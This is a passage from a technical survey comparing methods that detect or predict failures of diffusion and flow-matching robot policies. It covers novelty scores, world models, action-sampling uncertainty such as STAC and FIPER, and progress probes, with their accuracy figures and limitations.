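Each simulated setting had 1,000 or 2,000 test rollouts with flow-matching policies. Diffusion policies are slower to run, so they had 125 or 250. Each hardware setting had 20 or 50. The researchers ranked the scores by two kinds of accuracy in every setting. The simulation results below are for the flow-matching policies.

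| | Simulation: in the top three | Simulation: best | Hardware: in the top three | Hardware: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 of 16 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| PCA with k-means | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The paper's count of how often logpZO came first in simulation is 9 of 16 in a figure caption but 10 in the text. This discrepancy doesn't matter much for the comparison, since logpZO leads either way.

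The choice of accuracy measure matters more. In simulation, logpZO did particularly well on weighted accuracy, while RND did well on balanced accuracy. Weighted accuracy here adds the catch rate, weighted by the share of rollouts that succeed, to one minus the false-alarm rate, weighted by the share that fail. If 90% of rollouts succeed, the catch rate gets 90% of the weight. This favors scores that trigger alarms often, so an operator tired of false alarms might prefer RND.

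The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures appear to average the best-performing score in each setting. An engineer without failure data can't know in advance which score that will be, so a single score chosen beforehand would probably do somewhat worse. Even 76% is modest for a robot that rarely fails. If it meant catching 76% of failures and raising false alarms on 24% of successful rollouts, only one alarm in seven on the packing arm would be real.

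The hardware results also rest on very few failures. With two failures in a setting, catching one more raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points.

logpZO was among the three fastest scores at detecting failures in seven of the eight simulated settings. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step or less on the two tasks where the researchers timed it. But in the examples they show, it detects failures already under way, jumping when the nut slips out of the gripper, the hammer drops or a fold goes wrong.

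### Checking what happens next with a world model

All of these scores judge a moment, or a very short stretch, by whether it looks familiar, so they can miss failures in which ordinary-looking moments occur in an abnormal order. If the packing arm lifts but the part stays on the table, the raised gripper and the part on the table both look familiar, even though the part should have moved with the gripper.

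A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after given actions. Engineers can fit one on successes and compare its prediction with what the cameras then show. The prediction error is

s = ‖z_predicted − z_observed‖²,

where z is a compressed version of the camera image. Ward and colleagues use this error and also the model's own uncertainty, which is the average standard deviation of its predictions. By building on a video encoder that NVIDIA had already trained, they needed fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. They report a failure detection rate 3.8% higher than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of its trainable parameters.

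One of their tests shows how an evaluation can confuse novelty with failure. In a simulated task, the robot pushes a blue T-shaped block into a slot. To produce failures, the researchers recoloured the block orange or green, halved its friction, or removed it. The uncertainty score was generally higher on all four kinds of failure than on successes. But every failed rollout had one of these changes and no successful rollout did, so a score that responded to the colour orange would appear to predict failure on the orange blocks.

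Huang and colleagues ran a more informative test on surgical tasks. Their system, FoMo-FD, learns from 250 demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post). It also learns from 100 demonstrations for each of two tasks on a real surgical robot (pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt tube). A flow-matching world model takes four compressed past images and the next four commanded actions, and learns the distribution of the image at the end of those actions.

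FoMo-FD doesn't use plain prediction error as its main score. It takes the image that the camera actually recorded, runs the flow backwards to turn it into noise, and scores the squared length of that noise. This is the idea behind logpZO, except that the result now depends on what came before and what the robot was told to do. The researchers set each alarm threshold at the highest score in 19 successful rollouts, then tested on 320 failed and 80 successful ones. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the results were:

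| Score | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| World model, observed image mapped back to noise | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without the commanded actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| RND | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| World model, prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| World model, uncertainty | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Prediction error did surprisingly badly, given that it came from the same world model as the best score. Huang and colleagues suggest that it penalises harmless variation. If a needle can swing either way after a good grasp, a single predicted image will sometimes be wrong. The threshold makes this worse, because one large error in one successful rollout is enough to set it high. Uncertainty has a different problem, which is that it measures the model's confidence in its forecast without comparing that forecast with the observed image.

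The results also differ by kind of failure and by camera:

| Failures | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping or holding | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Position and alignment | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Disturbed scene | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Sensing and actuation | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| Failures the policy produced by itself (90) | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Failures the researchers induced (230) | 98.7% | 56.5% |

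In the last two rows, FoMo-FD with the wrist camera missed 11 of the 90 natural failures but only 3 of the 230 induced ones. Nine of those 11 were misaligned rings or shunts, so the gap may arise more because misalignment is hard to see than because the failures were natural. Either way, testing only on induced failures such as dropped objects and blood on the lens would have overstated how well FoMo-FD detects failures.

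Camera placement mattered even more. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD caught 46.2% of failures and logpZO caught 47.2%. The wrist camera is close to the instrument tip, where most of these failures happen.

The two scores also miss different failures. When the simulated needle task began with the objects in unusual positions, FoMo-FD caught 3 of 20 failures from the fixed camera, while logpZO caught 19. A scene that is odd from the start can still develop normally. When the camera froze and repeated old frames, logpZO caught 1 of 10 failures from the wrist camera and FoMo-FD caught 9, because repeated frames look familiar but don't show the changes the robot's actions should produce. Raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold increased the fixed camera's catch rate to 64.1%, with no false alarms in 80 successful rollouts.

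At least as tested, FoMo-FD detects failures rather than predicting them. Huang and colleagues counted a failure as caught only if the score exceeded the threshold at or after the moment annotators judged the failure had begun, and the average delay with the wrist camera was 0.98 seconds. The 2.5% false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks, since it comes from two rollouts out of 80. Over four training runs, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a catch rate of 93.4%.

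### Harmless novelty and familiar failures

If someone puts a coffee mug on the packing table, well away from the arm, the policy will probably behave as before, but a score fitted on recordings without the mug may rise sharply. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a real robot, most scores exceeded thresholds set in the normal scene on many successful rollouts once the scene changed, and in some cases on nearly all of them.

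Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *PATCH*. They recorded two robot arms folding a towel and putting a cup on a rack, and took 400 short windows from the recordings. Some windows showed nothing unusual. Others showed clutter away from the arm's path, a hand or towel briefly in the way, or an obstacle that stayed in the way, which was the only case that called for an alarm.

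| | False alarms, nothing unusual | False alarms, clutter | False alarms, brief obstruction | Lasting obstacles caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA with k-means | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| RND | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

PCA with k-means looks excellent when tested only on undisturbed work and lasting obstacles. RND raises far fewer false alarms but misses two thirds of the obstacles.

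PATCH, the researchers' own method, predicts how each patch of the overhead image should change given the action chunk. It ignores changes explained by the robot's own movement, counts only patches along the path the arm is about to take, and waits to see whether the change persists. When the researchers started with a score based on changes in image patches, restricting it to the arm's path lowered the false alarm rate for clutter from 12% to 4%, but the rate for brief obstructions stayed at 91%. That rate fell only after they added the predictions and the waiting.

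This works well for obstacles, which is what the test contained. The filter for the robot's own movement also covers the gripper and any object it holds, so PATCH could easily miss a part slipping between the fingers. It also needs a fixed, calibrated camera.

The opposite mistake is to give a low score to a failure that looks familiar. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a policy that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. If the packing arm puts the wrong part in the box with a normal movement, every image may resemble one from a success. More demonstrations won't help, because the observations are normal. The score would have to take into account which part the customer ordered.

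Scores can also depend on the wrong part of the observation. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes followed simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, more than the images. That can work well when a slip makes the gripper close further than usual, but it won't help when a part sticks to one finger, because the gripper opens on schedule and only the camera shows the part is still there. An engineer can check for this by replaying a failed rollout with the gripper readings replaced by normal ones and seeing whether the score still rises.

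### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better networks would not necessarily fix these errors, because even the exact probability density of normal data is not enough by itself to tell which observations are anomalies.

Le Lan and Dinh start from the fact that density depends on how the data are described. Suppose an engineer records the packing arm's grip force in newtons and then switches to the logarithm of the force. The recordings contain the same information, and the same grasps count as failures. But the logarithm spreads out small forces and squeezes large ones together, so the densities change, and an observation that was among the least likely may become one of the more likely. Le Lan and Dinh hold that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should give the same answer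 in both descriptions, and that density-based detectors don't.

They then show that, for any continuous distribution that is positive everywhere on a convex space, an invertible change of description can make the density the same at every point, so that nothing looks anomalous. Another can give each point nearly any density, including densities that make all the anomalies look more normal than any other point.

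Le Lan and Dinh build an image of 15,625 pixels, almost all of them shades of black, with a few white ones. The white pixels have as high a density as the black ones because they are all almost exactly the same colour, which concentrates their probability in a tiny region. Scoring by the true density therefore identifies a particular dark grey as anomalous, rather than the white that most people would choose.

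logpZO maps observations to a Gaussian, whose typical samples are well understood. One problem with this approach is that typical samples are not the most probable points. In 100 dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian sample averages 100 and falls between about 74 and 130 in 95% of cases. A vector of zeros has a squared length of 0, so a score based on squared length rates it as the most normal observation possible, even though in practice no sample will come close to it. This problem applies to logpZO when it follows the full flow. In the one-step version, a well-trained network should output zero for familiar observations, so a low score is not suspicious.

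An engineer could instead flag squared lengths that are too far from 100 in either direction, which is essentially a typicality test. But this doesn't solve the other problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any normal point and any anomaly, there is an invertible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. So knowing that successes as a whole map to a Gaussian isn't enough to be certain where one particular observation will land.

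These proofs show only that misleading descriptions exist, and people don't choose encoders to produce them. In practice the scores do much better than guessing, presumably because encoders trained on useful tasks tend to place similar situations close together. But related errors occur with ordinary data. Le Lan and Dinh cite experiments in which models trained on one standard image collection failed to recognise images from a quite different one as outliers.

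What the proofs rule out is the hope that a better density model will be enough by itself. Something has to supply knowledge of which differences matter. Le Lan and Dinh point to density ratios,

s(x) = p_background(x) / p_success(x),

which stay the same under any invertible change of description. The catch is that the engineer must specify the background distribution, and that means guessing what failures look like.

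### Discarding harmless anomalies with a vision-language model

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) introduces FIDeL, which uses a novelty score to flag possible anomalies. It then uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to discard the harmless ones.

The novelty score is a form of Mahalanobis distance. FIDeL divides each image from the demonstrations into patches and stores, for every time step and patch, the mean and standard deviation of each feature. When a new image arrives, it computes the cost of matching each new patch to each stored one, with differences measured in standard deviations. It then finds the cheapest way to match all the patches at once, a calculation known as optimal transport. The score is the lowest total cost over all time steps,

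s = minₜ min_γ Σ γ(p, q) c(p, q, t),

where c(p, q, t) is the cost of matching new patch q to stored patch p at step t, and γ says how much of each patch to match with which. Taking the minimum over time steps means that a robot working slower than the demonstrator doesn't look abnormal for that reason.

If enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL queries Qwen 2.5, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a heatmap of the flagged patches. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure.

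Rolland and colleagues tested the system on BotFails, a dataset they collected by steering an arm through ten tasks such as making coffee, sorting screws and measuring voltage. It includes harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past in the background, as well as real failures such as a spilled cup. They also used recordings of a learned policy soldering. Before any filtering, the novelty scores separated normal images from anomalous ones, harmless anomalies included, with these AUROCs:

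| | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's novelty score | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| logpZO | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| lopO | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.50 | 0.81 |

In a harder test, Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal. The false-alarm rate on soldering rose by 23 percentage points without the vision-language model. They report a catch rate of 85.8% and a false-alarm rate of 25.2% with the model. They also report a 17.38% gain in failure-detection accuracy on BotFails over existing methods.

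These rates are for single images, not whole rollouts. If a quarter of the harmless images set off the alarm, and one alarm is enough to interrupt the robot, few long rollouts would finish without interruption. More would finish if the false alarms were concentrated in a few rollouts, but the rates don't show whether they are.

The approach also needs someone to write a task description good enough for the model to judge what matters. The model has to recognise a failure from two still images and a heatmap, and in the soldering recordings it sometimes classified a real failure as harmless. The demonstrations must cover enough ordinary variation, or the novelty score will trigger the model so often that the system slows down.

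Matching each image to whichever time step fits best also has a drawback, because it doesn't check the order of events. If a robot presses three buttons in the wrong order, each image still matches some moment of a demonstration. The score stays low, so the mistake never reaches the vision-language model.

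## Reading uncertainty from the actions of diffusion and flow-matching policies

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) argues that unusual observations alone don't reliably signal a coming failure in large policies trained on many tasks. The policy's proposed movements are more direct evidence. If a coffee mug is on the packing table and the policy still proposes the same reach for the same part, the mug probably doesn't matter.

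Diffusion and flow-matching policies generate each action chunk from random noise, so an engineer can easily draw fifty chunks from the same observation and compare them, even though the robot needs only one. In a scene like the demonstrations, a well-trained network turns almost any noise into one of a few sensible movements. In an unfamiliar scene, training has done little to constrain the output, so the chunks may vary widely. This isn't guaranteed, because the training loss doesn't require chunks to vary more in unfamiliar scenes.

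### Why variance misleads

Variance is the obvious measure of scatter. Suppose the packing arm has to carry a part past a tall carton. An engineer draws 32 chunks and records how far left or right the gripper would be as it passes. In one scene, 16 chunks go 5 cm to the left and 16 go 5 cm to the right, and both routes clear the carton. In another, the chunks spread evenly over eight 2 cm bins, from 8 cm left to 8 cm right, so several would hit it.

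Entropy measures the scatter differently. If pᵢ is the share of samples in bin i,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With two equally full bins this is log 2, and with eight it is log 8.

| | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters | 25 cm² | 0.69 |
| Even spread over eight bins | 21 cm² | 2.08 |

The variance is slightly higher in the scene where every chunk is fine, while the entropy is three times as high in the scene where the policy is in trouble. (With base-2 logarithms, the entropies are 1 and 3 bits.)

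Entropy doesn't measure whether the actions are good, so eight equally good ways to grasp a part would also score 2.08. It depends on the bin width, because narrow enough bins will split even a tight cluster. It also reflects both how much the demonstrators varied and how little the policy has learned about the scene, and more data can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

### STAC compares successive plans

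*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a monitor called Sentinel. One of its two parts, statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), checks whether the policy's planned actions stay consistent from one decision to the next.

In their experiments the robot carries out the first 4 or 8 actions of each 16-action chunk before the policy produces the next. The unused end of the old chunk and the beginning of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would be unfair, since one might go left and the other right by chance. STAC therefore draws a batch of 32 or 256 chunks at each decision and measures the distance between the two batches over the shared moments. The usual distance is the maximum mean discrepancy,

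D = E[K(a, a′)] + E[K(b, b′)] − 2E[K(a, b)], with K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β),

where a and a′ come from the old batch, b and b′ from the new one, and β sets how close two movements must be to count as similar.

For the packing arm, K is about 1 when two chunks take the same route around the carton and about 0 when they take different routes. If both batches are split evenly between left and right, D = ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so having two options does not increase the distance. If the old batch all goes left and the new one all goes right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set on successful rollouts.

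Agia and colleagues reason that a chunk of actions contains an implicit forecast of how the scene will develop. If the part stays in the gripper, the next observation fits the old plan and the new plan is similar, whereas the plans diverge if the part slips.

In a simulated task called PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. In another simulated task, in which two robots close the lids of a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successes, while the variance of the samples caught only 26% of failures. This task offers few alternative routes, so multiple valid behaviours are evidently not the only reason variance performs poorly. When the boxes had unusual sizes but the policy still closed them, STAC raised false alarms on 7% of rollouts, while scores based on how unfamiliar the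 observations were raised them on every rollout.

On PushT, the catch rate fell from 95% to 61% when the robot replanned after every 2 actions instead of every 8, because too little changes in two steps for the plans to diverge. Agia and colleagues also tried setting the threshold on human demonstrations, and false alarms rose significantly. Huang and colleagues did not have this problem with their image-based score, so an engineer should check whether demonstrations work for each score separately.

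Later tests were less favourable. Römer and colleagues point out that STAC also reacts when a policy settles on one of several good options. If the old batch is split evenly between left and right and every action in the new batch goes left, D = ½ + 1 − 1 = ½, although nothing is wrong. In their experiments, STAC caught only 9%, 35% and 49% of failures on three simulated tasks with many valid behaviours.

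One of those tasks was PushT, using rollouts that Agia and colleagues had released, yet STAC's balanced accuracy was 0.71 instead of over 0.90. The two groups set thresholds differently, and Römer and colleagues summed the distances over a recent window instead of the whole rollout. A running total grows with time, and failed rollouts usually last longer. When Römer and colleagues tested running totals, accuracy sometimes rose, especially on tasks where failures ran much longer than successes, but the alarms came much later. So some of STAC's original accuracy probably came from elapsed time. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that STAC was the best score in 4 of their 16 simulated comparisons, but its alarms usually came later than the average successful rollout takes to finish.

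### FIPER combines entropy with novelty

Römer and colleagues' own predictor, FIPER, uses the entropy of the sampled action chunks. At each decision, it draws a batch of chunks and computes where each action would put the gripper in three-dimensional space. For each future time step, it divides that space into cells and computes the entropy of the distribution of samples across them. It sums these entropies over the chunk to get the action-chunk entropy, then sums this score over the most recent decisions.

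Computing the entropy separately at each time step keeps the number of cells small enough for a batch of about 30 chunks, but the score doesn't show whether the positions form a coherent movement. If half the chunks go left throughout and half go right, every step contributes 1 bit, and chunks that jump between left and right at random would get the same score. The entropy also covers only the gripper's position, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about when to let go of a part unless that uncertainty changes where the arm goes.

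FIPER's second score is random network distillation (RND), applied to features from the policy's own image encoder. The alarm sounds only when both scores exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues require both because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and uncertain moments also occur in successful rollouts.

The researchers tested FIPER in five environments. In simulation, a robot arm sorted two blocks into boxes by colour, placed a block on a target area, or pushed the T. On real hardware, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. The sorting and placing tasks used flow-matching policies, and the other three used diffusion policies. FIPER learned from 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. To provoke failures, the researchers changed the size or position of objects and twisted the rope about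 its own axis. The twist was not visible in the images until the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back.

The table gives balanced accuracy, with the window and threshold type chosen for each method according to its results over all the tasks.

| | PCA with k-means | logpZO | STAC | RND alone | Entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
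| Placing a block | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rope pretzel | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER has the best average, but it isn't the outright winner on any simulated task. logpZO did slightly better on sorting, PCA with k-means did better on placing a block, and STAC tied with FIPER on PushT. FIPER never does badly, which matters when an engineer has to choose a score in advance.

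The evidence for adding RND to the entropy is weaker than it looks from the averages, because the whole gain comes from the two real tasks, which had 20 test rollouts each. On the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test rollouts in total, entropy alone and FIPER both average 0.70.

FIPER also warned earlier than competing methods, on average after 30% of the allowed time, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. It caught 92% of failures but raised false alarms on 35% of successful rollouts. At the packing arm's 5% failure rate, only about one alarm in eight would be real. The test included many deliberately altered scenes, so the false-alarm rate might be lower in ordinary work.

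Römer and colleagues also tried sounding the alarm when either score was high. The results depend on how sensitive the thresholds are:

| Alarm rule | Thresholds | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Sensitive | 91% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Either score high | Sensitive | 100% | 95% | 0.53 |
| Both scores high | Cautious | 59% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Either score high | Cautious | 93% | 57% | 0.68 |

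With sensitive thresholds, the "either" rule was useless because it raised an alarm on almost every rollout. With cautious thresholds, it is usable. It catches about as many failures as the default rule and catches them sooner, after 20% of the allowed time, but it raises more false alarms. The earlier warning could be worth the extra false alarms for a robot carrying glass, but hardly for one packing plastic clips.

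### Diff-DAgger reuses the training loss

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) needs only one proposed chunk to decide when a robot should ask a human expert for help. The usual method was to train an ensemble of policies on different parts of the data and have the robot ask for help when they disagree. Like variance, this fails when there are several good options, because one policy may go left and another right, each with high confidence.

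Diff-DAgger checks the chunk against the loss on which the policy was trained. During training, a diffusion policy receives a demonstrated chunk with noise mixed in and learns to recover a target from it, such as the noise. At run time, Diff-DAgger does the same with the chunk that the policy has just proposed:

L = average of ‖target − f(O, √α A + √(1 − α) Z, t)‖²,

where O is the observation, A the proposed chunk, Z fresh noise, t the noise level, α the share of the chunk that remains at that level, and f the policy's network. The average covers 512 random combinations of noise and noise level. If O and A resemble the training data, the network should do well and the loss should be low. A left-hand route and a right-hand route can both get a low loss because the method never compares one with the other.

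To set the threshold, Lee and colleagues compute the same loss on the training data and take a high quantile, usually the 99th percentile. On most tasks the robot asks for help only if the loss stays above the threshold for two decisions in a row.

They tested this in simulation on policies that succeeded about half the time, with 100 rollouts per task. The pushing task used either one demonstrator, who always turned the block the same way, or two, who turned it in opposite directions.

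| | Diffusion loss: catch rate | False-alarm rate | Ensemble of five: catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 23% | 81% | 69% |
| Pushing, one demonstrator | 83% | 8% | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing, two demonstrators | 100% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 18% | 22% | 73% |

The two pushing rows show the problem with ensembles. With two demonstrators, the five policies already disagreed on the training data, which probably raised the threshold so much that the ensemble missed 71% of failures. The diffusion loss missed none, but its false alarms rose from 8% to 48% with the second demonstrator. Some of that rise may be due to the lower threshold that Lee and colleagues used for this setting, the 90th percentile.

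In one charger rollout, Diff-DAgger triggered a request for help at 9.1 seconds, when the charger slipped in the gripper. Another method triggered one at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger, and the ensemble never did.

Agia and colleagues tested a similar loss in the same year. Its accuracy on the box-closing task was 94%, close to STAC's 96%, but it did worse than STAC on PushT, where many routes are valid.

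### Which methods carry over to flow matching

STAC and action-chunk entropy need only sampled action chunks, so they work with any stochastic policy that outputs chunks. Römer and colleagues ran both methods on flow-matching policies, and Xu and colleagues also ran STAC on flow-matching policies.

Diff-DAgger depends on the diffusion loss, and Römer and colleagues say it does not directly apply to flow matching. Adapting it looks straightforward, though, because flow matching has a training loss of the same form. An engineer could blend the proposed chunk A with fresh noise Z and measure how far the network's output is from A − Z. It is an open question whether this would predict failures as well as the diffusion version does.

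More recent work estimates uncertainty from the flow itself. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) measures how much the path from noise to chunk bends, which it calls denoising acceleration. Bending can indicate uncertainty because the network is trained so that, ideally, it outputs the average direction towards all the chunks that could lie ahead at each point on the path. If only one chunk suits the observation, that direction never changes and the path is straight. If several do, the path first heads between them and then bends towards one. The engineer can measure this while generating the single chunk that the robot needs anyway, with no extra samples, training or labels. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) also reports a useful uncertainty signal in the directions that a pretrained flow-matching VLA outputs.

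The same argument suggests that some paths would also bend when there are two good routes round the carton, particularly paths that start from noise midway between the two. A high score could therefore mean only that the robot has two good routes to choose from.

A method that can run on a large VLA may still predict failures poorly. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested several predictors on π0.5, a flow-matching VLA. On 600 simulated rollouts, action-chunk entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79, while STAC's was 0.48, no better than guessing. On a real arm, neither distinguished failed moments from normal ones well, with average AUROCs below 0.6.

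### What repeated sampling costs

A diffusion policy that takes 100 denoising steps needs 25,600 network evaluations to produce 256 chunks, the batch size Römer and colleagues used for PushT. For their flow-matching policies, they drew 32 chunks at 16 steps each, so a decision needed 512 evaluations. A graphics processor runs many of these evaluations in parallel, but they still add to the computing load.

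Xu and colleagues timed STAC with 256 samples at 1.45 seconds per step on an A6000 graphics card. That is 36 to 44 times as long as logpZO took on the same tasks, so they left STAC out of their hardware tests. If the packing arm replans every half second, it can't wait 1.45 seconds for a risk score. Drawing fewer samples would save time, but Xu and colleagues warn that it makes the statistics less reliable.

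Other papers report a much smaller overhead. Agia and colleagues call it negligible, and Bhardwaj and colleagues list 0.4 milliseconds for STAC on the same model of graphics card. That figure presumably covers only the comparison of the batches, not the sampling, so published timings may not be directly comparable. Sampling also takes more computation with larger policies. A VLA can process the images and the instruction once for all the samples, but each sample still needs its own passes through the part of the network that produces actions.

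Diff-DAgger is faster than the ensemble because it generates only the one action chunk the robot needs anyway, and it passes the 512 noisy copies through the network together in a single step. On the pushing task, this cut inference time by a factor of 3.8.

### Policies that are consistently wrong

All these scores can miss a policy that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a customer orders a blue clip and the packing arm reaches for a grey one. The entropy is low if every sampled chunk reaches for the grey clip, and STAC's distance is close to zero if the next batch does too. If the movement resembles one from the demonstrations, the diffusion loss is probably low as well.

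Agia and colleagues built a simulated task that shows how serious this can be. Two robots had to drape a cloth over a box. When the box was in an unusual position, the policy tended to let go of the cloth too early, and it did so smoothly and consistently. STAC detected 12% of the failures, and the variance of the samples detected none.

FIPER makes this worse because it raises an alarm only when both scores are high. RND might well detect from the observations that a box is in the wrong place, but FIPER would raise no alarm while the entropy stayed low.

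Sentinel's other half addresses this problem by asking a vision-language model whether the task is getting anywhere. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The prompt tells it to write its own questions about what the robot and the objects are doing, answer them, and then classify the rollout as fine or failing. The robot stops if either STAC or the model raises an alarm. On tasks where many failures were smooth or easy to see, the results were:

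| | STAC: catch rate | Vision-language model: catch rate | Sentinel: catch rate | Sentinel: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a box (simulated) | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Closing a box (simulated) | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The real-world test had only 10 failures and 10 successes, but the pattern across the tasks supports combining the two scores. Sentinel can raise an alarm when either of its detectors fires because they catch different kinds of failure and each raises few false alarms. FIPER's scores are both noisy and measure two symptoms of the same failure, so requiring both to agree makes more sense.

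The vision-language check was slow. In the cloth task, its alarms came an average of 12 seconds into rollouts that were limited to about 13 seconds, so it detected failures rather than predicting them. GPT-4o also took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because a robot that stalls or drifts rarely needs to be stopped immediately. For the grey clip, a late alarm is still useful if somebody can take the clip out before the box ships.

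Which model worked also varied unpredictably between tasks. With the basic video prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised false alarms on 16% of successes in the cloth task and GPT-4o on 95%. In the box-closing task, the rates were 69% for Claude and 11% for GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable than these 2024 ones, but an engineer would still need to test the chosen model on the robot's own camera views.

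### Reading progress from inside the policy

Bhardwaj and colleagues measure progress without a second large model. Their progress probe is a linear function of the VLA's internal activations, and it needs no failure data. They run successful demonstrations through the VLA and label each moment with the share of the rollout that remains,

r = 1 − t/T,

where t is the elapsed time and T the length of that demonstration. Linear regression then fits the probe to predict r. At run time, the score is the gap between the probe's estimate and the share that would remain in a rollout of average length T̄:

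s = r̂ − (1 − t/T̄).

If packing usually takes 120 seconds, a quarter of the task (0.25) should remain at second 90. If the part is still in the tray and the probe's estimate is 0.6, the score is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, which means the robot is behind schedule.

The methods reached these AUROCs on the 600 simulated rollouts, half of which were failures. The second column shows results for methods trained on three tasks and tested on three others.

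| | Needs failures for training | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| logpZO | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Action-chunk entropy | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The probe nearly matches *SAFE*, which learned from 300 failed rollouts. On familiar tasks, logpZO performs about as well as the probe, but its performance drops sharply on new tasks, while the probe's does not. The probe adds almost no computing time because the VLA already computes the activations.

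At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 19% of failures by halfway through the rollout and 64% by the end, so its warnings were not especially early.

The score also depends directly on elapsed time, so even if the probe's estimate never changed, s would rise steadily and reach its highest values in the longest rollouts, which are usually the failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare the probe with elapsed time alone, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.91 comes from the activations. They do provide indirect evidence that the activations contribute something. When they fitted the same kind of probe to three vision-language models, with the same time dependence in the score, the AUROCs were 0.61, 0.81 and 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the VLA in that test.

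The hardware results are less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 20 rollouts on each of six tasks and report that the probe had the highest AUROC both for whole rollouts and for individual moments. For individual moments, they give averages of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO. But the simple means of the six task scores are 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, so the ranking depends on the averaging method. In tests on every possible set of three tasks held out from training, the probe led more clearly, scoring 0.81 to logpZO's 0.69.

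The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Its AUROC was 0.26, much worse than guessing, but rose to 0.84 when the probe was trained without that task. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance during a normal movement, and that the spill covers too little of the image to change the activations much. The grey clip could cause a similar problem. If the arm packs it at the usual pace, a probe that tracks the movement more than the order will show the task as on schedule.

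## Setting the alarm threshold without failures

An engineer must choose the score above which the predictor raises an alarm. With plenty of labelled failures, the engineer could compare the catch rates and false-alarm rates of several thresholds, but with only successes, they can control only the false-alarm rate. The usual method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from calibration rollouts (here, successful rollouts held back from fitting) and bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming a particular distribution of scores.

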